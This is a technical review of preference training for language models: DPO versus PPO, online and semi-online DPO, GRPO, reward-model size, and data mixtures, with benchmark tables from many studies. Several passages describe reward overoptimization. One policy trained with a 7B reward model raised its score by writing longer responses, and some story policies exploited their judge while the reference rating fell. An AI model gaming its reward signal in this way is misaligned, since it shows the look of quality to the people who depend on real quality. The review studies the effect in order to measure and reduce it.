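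High AlpacaEval scores also don't seem to require GPT-4's labels. The Chatbot Arena datasets, in which volunteers chose the preferred responses, raised instruction following by about 6.5 points, not far behind UltraFeedback. Geng and colleagues used no judge for their pairs from two small Qwen models, yet the pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2 to 36.1, more than the GPT-4o-labelled Tülu 3 data did. When they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, it agreed with the model-size rule 80.5% of the time, and the results were similar except on AlpacaEval 2. The published averages imply that the AlpacaEval 2 score fell, whereas a simple match between labeller and judge would have raised it. GPT-4's preferences evidently overlap a good deal with people's and with whatever distinguishes larger models from smaller ones, which could be quality, style or both.

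UltraFeedback modestly improves scores on benchmarks without an LLM judge. In a comparison by Djuhera and colleagues on 14 such benchmarks, it raised the average by 1.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while TuluDPO raised it by 3.9 and 3.0. UltraFeedback improved GSM8k, MATH and TruthfulQA on both models, so some of its benefit carries over to tasks with fixed answers. Specialised data can improve results more in its own field, but it can also reduce scores elsewhere. A dataset of code pairs raised HumanEval on the Llama model from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

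## Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO compared on the same data

The comparison of 14 datasets used only DPO. To measure the algorithm's effect, Ivison and colleagues took five of those datasets and trained one policy with DPO and one with PPO on each, starting from the same SFT model. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO used and took the policy's prompts from those pairs. PPO also learned from new responses that its policy generated, but both algorithms used the same preference labels.

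In the table, the last five columns give PPO's score minus DPO's. Factuality is left out because it never differs by more than 0.7.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
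| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

The SFT model, from which both DPO and PPO start, averages 56.8. On UltraFeedback, DPO raises that average by 4.2 points, and PPO raises it by 1.2 points more than DPO. The study didn't fine-tune the SFT model on the chosen responses, so these figures don't show how much that would have raised the average.

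PPO leads on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference is statistically significant in the study's test (p < 0.05). The average lead is still small, not much more than the 0.5-point gap between the study's two reported results for the same PPO set-up. On HH-RLHF and Nectar, PPO's lead is smaller than that gap.

In most categories, the average difference between PPO and DPO depends heavily on one dataset. PPO's entire safety gain over DPO comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO still scored 12 points below the SFT model. Over the other four datasets, PPO's safety score averages 0.2 points below DPO's. Without Nectar, PPO's reasoning gain shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3 and its truthfulness loss from 2.5 to 1.1. Coding is the only category where PPO beats DPO on every dataset. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowers the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points and PPO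 raises it by 1.3, so more than half of PPO's advantage comes from avoiding DPO's loss.

PPO scored only 0.1 points higher than DPO on instruction following overall because a loss on one benchmark offset its gains on the others. PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, both of which use GPT-4 as the judge. It must therefore have scored about 3 points or more below DPO on IFEval, which uses a program to check responses.

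### The repeat on Llama 3

On Llama 3 8B, the SFT model averages 61.3, DPO on UltraFeedback 64.1, and PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9. (The paper's text reverses the order of DPO and PPO, but its table is clear.) Both algorithms lowered reasoning scores, from 58.6 to 56.2 with DPO and to 57.0 with PPO, and slightly lowered coding scores.

PPO's lead on Llama 3 comes entirely from instruction following, where it scores 56.0 against DPO's 50.4. Over the other five categories, DPO averages 66.9 and PPO 66.7. A reader who doesn't trust GPT-4 to judge models trained on its own preferences would therefore see no advantage for PPO.

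Lambert, who co-wrote the study, says in *RLHF roundup*, a post on Interconnects, that people in industry had told him privately that PPO beats DPO by "well more than 5% on average", without saying on which benchmarks. His team wanted to find out whether they were missing something by relying on DPO. He adds that their early attempts to use PPO on other base models had been less successful than the Llama 2 runs.

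### Two explanations for PPO's lead

Ivison's group suggests that step-by-step reasoning may account for PPO's reasoning gains. They noticed that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to work through a mathematics or reasoning problem in steps, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. I'd give this explanation limited weight, because their benchmark prompts did contain worked examples (eight for GSM8k and three for Big Bench Hard), so the DPO models had the same cue to reason in steps on those benchmarks. The explanation also leaves open why PPO would encourage models to reason this way.

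The other explanation is that PPO trains on the policy's own current responses, whereas DPO trains on a fixed dataset, which doesn't correct the responses the policy produces as it changes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example how this can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is at its minimum when B's probability is zero, whatever nonzero probability A has. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always produces A.

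PPO rules this policy out, since the KL penalty is infinite for a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. The example is extreme, because real language models give every response some probability. But DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which also shifts probability to other responses. If those responses are bad, PPO will soon sample some of them and the reward model can give them low scores, whereas DPO with a fixed dataset never trains on them.

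### Holding the loss fixed

The Ivison comparison changes both the algorithm and the source of the responses, so it can't separate their effects. A month earlier, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had separated them in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the same loss throughout. This was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the log-ratio margin towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. The offline version trained on responses from a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on responses sampled from the current policy and ranked by a preference model trained on the same dataset.

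They then compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither online nor offline training could win just by moving the policy further from that model. On four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations), online training generally gave better policies at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the set-up favoured offline training, because the team tried many settings for it and only one fixed set for online training. A separate preference model compared the policies' responses, so the result depends on how well that model predicts human preferences.

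Tang's group then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider variety of online responses nor their higher quality convincingly explained it, and larger policies didn't remove it. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own output.

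According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found that on-policy sampling matters most when the best responses are far from what the base model usually writes. They found the same for explicitly lowering the probability of bad responses, which SFT doesn't do.

PPO may also do worse when it trains on older responses. In the default set-up, the policy generated 64 responses before each update. Ivison's group also tried generating 512 responses at once and then making eight updates, so the last update used responses from a policy seven updates old. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is almost as large as the average gap between PPO and DPO, though it comes from single runs.

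### What happens when DPO gets fresh responses

If fresh responses are what matters, DPO should catch up with PPO once it has them. Xu's group tested this with iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a program labels them, and another round of DPO follows. In the safety tests on Llama 2 7B, 55.4% of answers were safe after ordinary DPO and 99.5% after PPO. An extra round of SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset, which brought the starting model closer to that data, raised DPO to 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO from there reached 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

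In general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and preferred DPO's in 30%. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 36% and iterative DPO's in 28%. Training DPO on new responses therefore closed part of the gap with PPO in dialogue and all of it in safety.

The gap between DPO and PPO remained in programming. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of problems after SFT, none after DPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. Iterative DPO also did worse than SFT at every model size tested on APPS, another programming benchmark. This is the best evidence that PPO has an advantage of its own. However, the iterative DPO runs on APPS weren't fully on-policy. When the model failed to write any correct program, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset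 as the chosen response. On hard problems, the training pairs therefore often matched someone else's code against the model's own, and the model could have learned differences unrelated to correctness.

Their PPO also took a lot of tuning. On the easiest APPS problems, a basic version with small batches cut the 34B model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. Tuning matters for DPO too. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by response length, and that version's average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings. In the same test, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and the better PPO run scored 55.5, so the choice between DPO and PPO mattered far less than the settings.

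### Online and semi-online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the clearest later test. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model generating the responses. They did so after every update in online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO, where every response came from the starting model. Offline DPO in this experiment therefore also learned from the model's own responses, which differed from the online ones mainly because older weights generated them.

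They also ran GRPO, always on responses from the current model and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For instruction following, an 8B reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group formed a pair for DPO. They trained separately for each task.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
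|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO got a little more than half of online DPO's improvement on Math500. Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same in mathematics, where the standard error on Math500 is more than a point. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO scored higher on ArenaHard, two chat benchmarks that use an LLM judge to compare responses. When Lanchantin's group paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, or added the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, the results hardly changed. Once training used newly generated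 responses, the choice of loss seemed to matter little.

The model probably improved less at chat than its scores suggest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after online DPO, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much more capable model, scored 43.5. Responses also grew longer during training, apparently because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The mathematics results don't have this problem, and they show the same gap between offline and online training.

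In mathematics, the responses also didn't need to be completely fresh, since updating the writing model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. For instruction following, training with the same interval was too unstable. In the online mathematics runs, the model's choice of next token became much less varied as training went on, and responses could suddenly become very short when the reference model stayed fixed.

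I read this as evidence that most of PPO's advantage comes from fresh on-policy responses. Tang's group found the gap using a single loss, and Lanchantin's group closed it while still using DPO. Neither group ran PPO, though, so this conclusion depends partly on PPO's similarity to GRPO. PPO may still have a real advantage on problems that the model rarely solves, since no one has repeated Xu's programming experiments with fully online DPO.

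A large gain doesn't require fresh responses either. The 6.2-point gain that Geng and colleagues got from two small Qwen models' responses came from offline DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, gained 5.2 points on the same pairs. They didn't run an online version, so we don't know how much more it would have added. Partly fresh data can also help. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, DPO improved when some of the responses came from the SFT model about to be trained, even though those responses stayed fixed during training.

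### Evidence from 2026

There seems to be no equally controlled comparison from 2026 that includes GRPO, but newer work mostly supports the same conclusion. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round, whereas existing methods can get worse with more rounds. It also proves that, under its assumptions, a carefully designed sampling scheme fixed before training converges in two rounds, so in theory well-chosen responses can partly make up for not being sampled from the latest model.

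*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, attributes GRPO's success on tasks with checkable answers to on-policy exploration, which it says DPO gives up in exchange for simplicity. The survey argues this from the structure of the algorithms, not from a new experiment. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialise a Llama model in statistics, found GRPO very sensitive to its settings and to the mix of training data. GRPO often improved some benchmark scores while lowering others, and the team switched to DPO. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that training on fresh responses doesn't guarantee a stable run.

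### The price of fresh responses

Ivison's group trained on TPUv3s, Google's AI processors, in pods of size 128 and 256. PPO on UltraFeedback, with a 13B policy and a 13B reward model, took three days on a pod of size 256, plus roughly 10 hours to train the reward model. DPO took 9 hours, but the paper doesn't give the pod size for that run. The full PPO recipe used about 9 times as much computation if DPO ran on the larger pod, or about 18 times as much if DPO ran on the smaller one and the reward model trained on the larger. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time.

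With this extra computation, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO in the 2024 study. Both methods used the same labels but different amounts of computation, so the study doesn't measure how well DPO could have done with 9 or 18 times as much. A team could have used the difference to generate and label more pairs, for example.

Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency advantage, because the policy has to generate responses throughout training and a reward model or program has to score them. It still needs no value model, unlike PPO, and each update uses only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups. Semi-online DPO saves time by keeping the model that generates responses fixed for several updates, so it can produce all the responses for those updates in parallel while training continues. *OPTune* (2024) reduced the work further by generating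 new responses for only selected prompts. Its win scores were comparable to those of fully online training, and clearly better than when it picked the same share of prompts at random.

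## Making the reward model larger

In the 2024 comparison of algorithms, PPO on UltraFeedback with a 13B reward model had the highest average, 62.2. Ivison and colleagues then trained a 70B reward model on the same 60,908 pairs and reran PPO with the same 13B policy and prompts.

| Category | SFT model | PPO, 13B reward model | PPO, 70B reward model | Change from 13B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
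| Factuality | 55.4 | 56.0 | 55.4 | −0.6 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 52.0 | 53.9 | +1.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 47.7 | 47.3 | −0.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 71.5 | 72.3 | +0.8 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.9 | +0.1 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 | +1.4 |
| Overall average | 56.8 | 62.2 | 62.8 | +0.6 |

The category changes add up to 3.2 points, or about half a point on the overall average. (The last row shows 0.6 because of rounding.) Reasoning accounts for 1.9 of the 3.2 points, all from GSM8k, which rose from 53 to 58. The reasoning score is the mean of GSM8k and Big Bench Hard, so the GSM8k gain alone would have raised it by 2.5. It rose by only 1.9, so Big Bench Hard must have fallen by about 1 point. By similar arithmetic, most of the gain in instruction following must have come from AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval, which gained about 3.6 points between them, while AlpacaEval 2 rose by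 just 0.6.

The overall gain is about the same size as the 0.5-point gap between the study's two reported scores for one PPO set-up, so it could be noise. The GSM8k gain is less likely to be noise, since the benchmark has about 1,300 test questions and the standard error of each score is roughly 1.4 points. The cause is less clear, because the runs with the 70B reward model also used a weaker KL penalty, which had helped only the larger reward model in pilot runs. The comparison is therefore fair for a team that tunes each set-up, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size.

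On Llama 3 8B, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. Reasoning again improved most, from 57.0 to 60.8, moving from below the SFT model's score to above it. Truthfulness rose by 3.2 points, while factuality and coding each fell by about 1 point.

Making the reward model five times larger therefore raised the Llama 2 average about as much as switching from DPO to PPO, which added 0.7 points across five datasets. The larger reward model helped more with grade-school mathematics. Its gain there was twice PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics, which Ivison and colleagues put at 2.5 points. The 70B model mainly needs more memory, since a reward model reads each finished response in one pass, which takes little time compared with writing it. The team still notes that the 13B model does almost as well for anyone short of hardware.

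### Modest gains on GLM models

Six months later, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested reward model size on a different family of models in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B, then trained it further with either a 9B or a 32B reward model, using the same data for both. They also varied the algorithm and the number of responses the policy wrote to each prompt. The averages below cover MATH, GSM8k, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and MMLU. The SFT model averages 50.7.

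| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 | +1.2 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 | +1.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 | +0.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 | +0.8 |

The larger reward model was better in every row, but its advantage halved when the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt instead of 4. Extra responses apparently compensate in part for a smaller reward model. With PPO and four responses, the larger model added 2.5 points on GPQA, 2.1 on MATH and 1.5 on GSM8k, but almost nothing on LiveCodeBench.

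MMLU fell from 71.4 before PPO to 70.4 with four responses and 69.4 with 16, but did not drop with GRPO. On AlignBench, a benchmark of general chat quality, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better than the one trained with the 32B model. Hou and colleagues suspect that the 32B model had overfitted to noise in the preference data. Their reward models learned from preferences for chat and from right-or-wrong marks for mathematics and code. Right-or-wrong marks are much less noisy than preferences, which fits with the larger model helping on reasoning but not on chat.

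They then kept the reward model at 32B and enlarged the policy. The average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA shrank from 4.4% with a 9B policy to 1.9% with a 200B one. The gain also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200B parameters, so the 32B reward model being much smaller than the largest policy can't be the whole reason. Larger policies also start from higher scores, which leaves them less to gain. Hou's group blames inaccurate reward models or the training algorithms, but did not run an experiment that separates the two.

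### A 7B reward model that pays for length

Nvidia's results suggest that size matters more. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters, all built on Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and used each to train the same 7B policy with GRPO. The policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but the reward models scored only the answer.

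The 72B reward model produced the highest ArenaHard score under style control, a statistical correction that removes the effect of length and formatting from an LLM judge's verdicts. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much higher without this correction than with it, because, as its training curves show, it had raised its reward by writing longer responses. Response length stayed far more stable with the 72B reward model. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller reward models are influenced more by a response's style than by its overall quality.

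The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the 7B reward model. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, so this is about one more problem solved per attempt at the set. Coding scores differed by less than 1 point.

Mathematics scores rose even though the training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming. Wang's team had removed those prompts after finding that mathematical prompts at this stage lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2%. They think preference training helps reasoning indirectly, by cutting repetition and padding, which leaves more of the model's limited response length for useful reasoning, but they didn't test this link separately. If they're right, a reward model that favours long responses would reduce this benefit.

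A larger reward model does not always score higher. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, the scores of the Qwen 2.5 reward models rose from 92.0 at 7B to 95.2 at 72B. But a reward model built on Qwen3 14B in its non-thinking mode scored 91.7, slightly below the 7B Qwen 2.5 model. Wang's team suggests that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

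### Judges that write their verdicts

The reward models described so far return a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement, such as which of two responses is better, sometimes after reasoning about it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained generative reward models with 0.6B to 14B parameters and used them to train policies with 0.6B to 8B parameters to write short stories. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

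No program can check whether a story is good, so the team first built a reference judge called Gold. They trained a 32B model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On held-out pairs, Gold picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The team then used Gold to label about 21,800 pairs as training data for the smaller judges, and later to rate the policies trained with those judges.

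The team trained the policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the small judge compared them twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the team dropped the pair. They saved a sample of the policy's stories every 10 updates for about 460 updates. They then used Gold's comparisons of these samples to give each stage of training an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

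The judges were either answer-only models, trained with SFT to name the better story immediately, or thinking models, trained with GRPO to reason first and rewarded for a correct verdict. The ratings below are averages over each run's five best stages.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
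| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Increasing the size of answer-only judges from 4B to 14B added 163 points, enough for the resulting policy to win about 72% of comparisons. The gains continued even when the judge was much larger than the 4B policy. Thinking judges also benefited from size, but the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

#### The fitted law

Raychev and colleagues summarise the runs with a formula that, for each type of judge, comes to

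$$\text{Elo}\;\approx\;c+a\,\log_2 P+b\,\log_2 R$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the policy, $R$ the number in the judge, and $c$ a constant. Doubling the policy adds $a$ points and doubling the judge adds $b$. For answer-only judges, $a$ is 176 and $b$ is 136. For thinking judges, they are 119 and 116.

The formula explains 95% of the variation in the 16 runs the team fitted it to, but it has six coefficients across the two types, and nobody has tested it on new runs. It can be far off even on the fitted runs. Going from a 4B to a 14B judge is 1.8 doublings, which should add about 245 points, 50% more than the 163 that the answer-only runs gained. The team also varied only one model's size at a time and kept the other at 4B. The formula therefore assumes that doubling the judge adds as many points for a small policy as for a large one, and the team didn't test this with two large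 models.

Hou's group found that larger policies gain less. This is compatible with the Elo ratings, which show a large benefit from using a larger policy. Hou's group measured how much each policy improved over its own starting point, while the Elo ratings measure how good the final stories are, so a larger policy can improve less and still write better stories.

#### When each policy peaks

With a 4B thinking judge, larger policies' ratings peaked sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4B policy peaked around update 320 and the 8B policy around update 130. In the 4B run, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising after the peak while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 501 on a separate Elo scale. This is overoptimization, and a more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses faster. With a 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy kept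 improving until update 450. Across all eight combinations of sizes, policies ended an average of 60 points below their peak with answer-only judges and 130 below with thinking judges. A team that trains for a fixed number of updates could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which sizes work best.

#### Thinking or answer-only

At every size, the thinking judges agreed with Gold's labels more often than the answer-only judges did. But policies trained with the answer-only judges were better in seven of the eight combinations, with an average lead of 107 points, and five of those leads were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. More training raised one 4B thinking judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy.

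The two types of judge also differed in training method, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result for 1.7B judges. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended with very low ratings from a much larger reference judge, while those trained with reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less. That reference judge was OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, whereas Gold is an answer-only model. In both cases, the better-performing judges were the same type as the reference judge, so the choice of reference might explain some of the conflict.

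#### The limits of a learned reference

The results on size have a similar weakness. Gold labelled the small judges' training data and also rated the final policies. A larger judge can presumably copy Gold more closely, including its quirks, so policies trained with larger judges should get higher ratings from Gold whether or not people would prefer their stories. Gold was trained on human-written stories, and nobody has checked its ratings of stories that a policy wrote after hundreds of updates. One quirk may be that Gold does not penalize repetition enough. When the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge was at its peak, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

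Raychev's team also tested 80 pairs of stories with a different judge, the 235B Qwen3 model. It preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to be conclusive. They checked only the comparison between thinking and answer-only judges this way, so the evidence on judge size still comes entirely from Gold. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly relies on a single 70B reward model, whose verdicts it used to train reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. One type of curve fitted the results at all three sizes.

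### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Policy | Reward model | Source of labels | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13B and 8B | 13B or 8B, then 70B | GPT-4 | Yes, weaker for 70B |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | 9B to 200B | Preferences, and right-or-wrong marks | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 7B to 72B | Mostly human annotators | None |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 0.6B to 14B | The 32B reference judge | Within the DPO loss |

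The three studies that used ordinary reward models roughly agree on mathematics. A larger reward model added 5 points on GSM8k for Ivison's group, about 2 on MATH for Hou's and about 3 on AIME 2025 for Wang's. The results differ mainly on chat. Larger reward models led to better ArenaHard scores and story ratings, but AlpacaEval 2 scores barely changed in the 2024 study, and AlignBench scores were higher with the smaller reward model.

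The KL penalty probably explains a good part of this. Wang's size comparison used no penalty, so the policy could drift towards whatever the reward model scored too highly, which for the 7B model included length. The penalty in the 2024 study limited such drift, and Ivison's group found that weakening it hurt the policy much more with the 13B reward model than with the 70B one.

In some of Wang's early runs with the 7B reward model, all with a light KL penalty, other training settings made a large difference. Training initially stayed stable for 350 updates. Averaging the loss within each response, so that long responses no longer counted for more, extended this to 550, and also restricting rewards to between −1 and 1 extended it to 950. The ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then to 50.8. Under style control, however, the last change lowered the score from 46.6 to 45.8, so its apparent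 gain came from style. With the 72B reward model and a different policy, leaving out all of these measures, including the KL penalty, made almost no difference. A small reward model therefore does better with careful tuning than the size comparison suggests, but tuning didn't stop it from rewarding style.

The source of the labels also matters because labels from a single model are consistent, so a larger reward model has more to learn from them, whereas human preferences contain disagreements that a large model can memorise. This would explain why the story ratings rose steadily with reward model size and AlignBench scores didn't. It can't be the whole explanation, because human annotators supplied most of Wang's labels and the largest reward model still did best.

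The benchmarks also differ in how much improvement they can show. Ivison's overall average gives a third of its weight to factuality and safety, which hardly changed with any reward model. An Elo rating has no ceiling and depends only on which response wins each comparison, so a slight but consistent improvement can produce a large lead. The type of policy may matter as well. A reward model that encourages length can hurt a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per problem more than it can hurt Tülu 2, whose responses were limited to 1,024 tokens.

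Finally, the studies cover different ranges of size, and the benefit may level off as reward models grow. Two experiments outside ordinary preference training suggest this. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7B model to decide when to use image tools, and used Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes as the reward model. On V*, a test of finding details in images, going from a 7B to a 14B reward model added 5.8 points, while the steps to 32B and then 72B added 2.1 points each. In *RANGER* (2026), which trained a search agent, an 8B judge gave worse results than an existing baseline, but a 128B judge was only marginally better than a 24B one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that PPO results levelled off once the reward model was reasonably good, and that building the reward model from a different model than the policy could hurt results more than a high benchmark score helped them.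 Replacing a reward model of 8B or less with a larger one thus looks more likely to help than going from about 30B to 70B, although Wang's best chat results came from the 72B model.

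## Training the reward model on more or cleaner data

A team can also change the reward model's training data while keeping its size the same. Ivison and colleagues tried this with a mixture of six datasets: UltraFeedback, Nectar, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF, StackExchange and PRM800k. Models trained on each of the first five had beaten the SFT model in the DPO comparison, and PRM800k was added for mathematics. They cut the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's size, which left about 260,000 pairs, less than a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. They then trained a 13B and a 70B reward model on the mixture and ran PPO with each on the UltraFeedback prompts.

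| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8k after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The data mixture helped more on RewardBench, while the larger model helped more on best-of-16 sampling. Compared with the 13B UltraFeedback model, the mixture added 18.8 points on RewardBench and 1.4 on best-of-16, and the larger model added 12.6 and 4.2. Doing both was no better than doing one. The 70B mixture model scored 5.9 points below the 13B mixture model on RewardBench, mostly because it did worse on reasoning questions, which are largely about code. Ivison's group suspects the noisy StackExchange pairs, since a 70B model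 has more capacity to fit noise, but confirming this would take a run without StackExchange.

After PPO, the mixture lowered the overall average at both sizes. The drop at 13B, from 62.2 to 61.6, could be noise. At 70B, the mixture raised AlpacaEval 2 by 4.9 points but lowered GSM8k by 6.5, a drop too large to be explained by the sample of test questions. That drop erased the mathematics gain that had been the main benefit of the larger reward model, even though the mixture included a mathematics dataset. Coding also fell by about a point at each size. With the study's weights, the AlpacaEval 2 gain adds 0.3 points to the overall average and the GSM8k loss subtracts 0.5. Someone building a chat assistant might still choose the mixture for its AlpacaEval 2 gain.

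### Pooling public datasets

The poor result extends beyond those six datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them together, then averaged each model's scores over seven reward model benchmarks. The model trained on the pooled data scored 68.9. The one trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 68.8, and the best single-dataset model, trained on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, scored 69.4. The half-point gap is probably noise, but the pooled data did no better than the best single dataset despite containing far more pairs.

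The best individual dataset for one benchmark can also do worse than the pool on another. Training on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena produced the highest score, 69.4, on a benchmark made of human votes from the same site. On RM-Bench, which tests whether good style can distract a reward model from bad content, the same votes produced a score of 58.4, compared with 70.2 for the pool.

Conflicts between datasets may explain why pooling fails. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as formatting. That makes sense, because if half the pairs favour caution and half favour directness, neither quality predicts the label. A cue that still predicts it slightly, such as bold text, then becomes more useful to the model. They call this finding under-studied and give no numbers for it.

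### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

Liu's group at Skywork AI collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. The cleaning starts from 80,000 pairs in the company's earlier dataset and has two stages. The first covers fewer than a million pairs and involves people. It runs for eight rounds:

1. Describe the pairs. Language models note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what qualities the user probably wants, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
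2. Verify some by hand. Annotators must look up factual claims with a search engine and have code executed. They may consult language models, but the final judgement has to be their own. The results are the "gold" pairs.
3. Train and test. The team trains a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and keeps the version that agrees best with the gold pairs.
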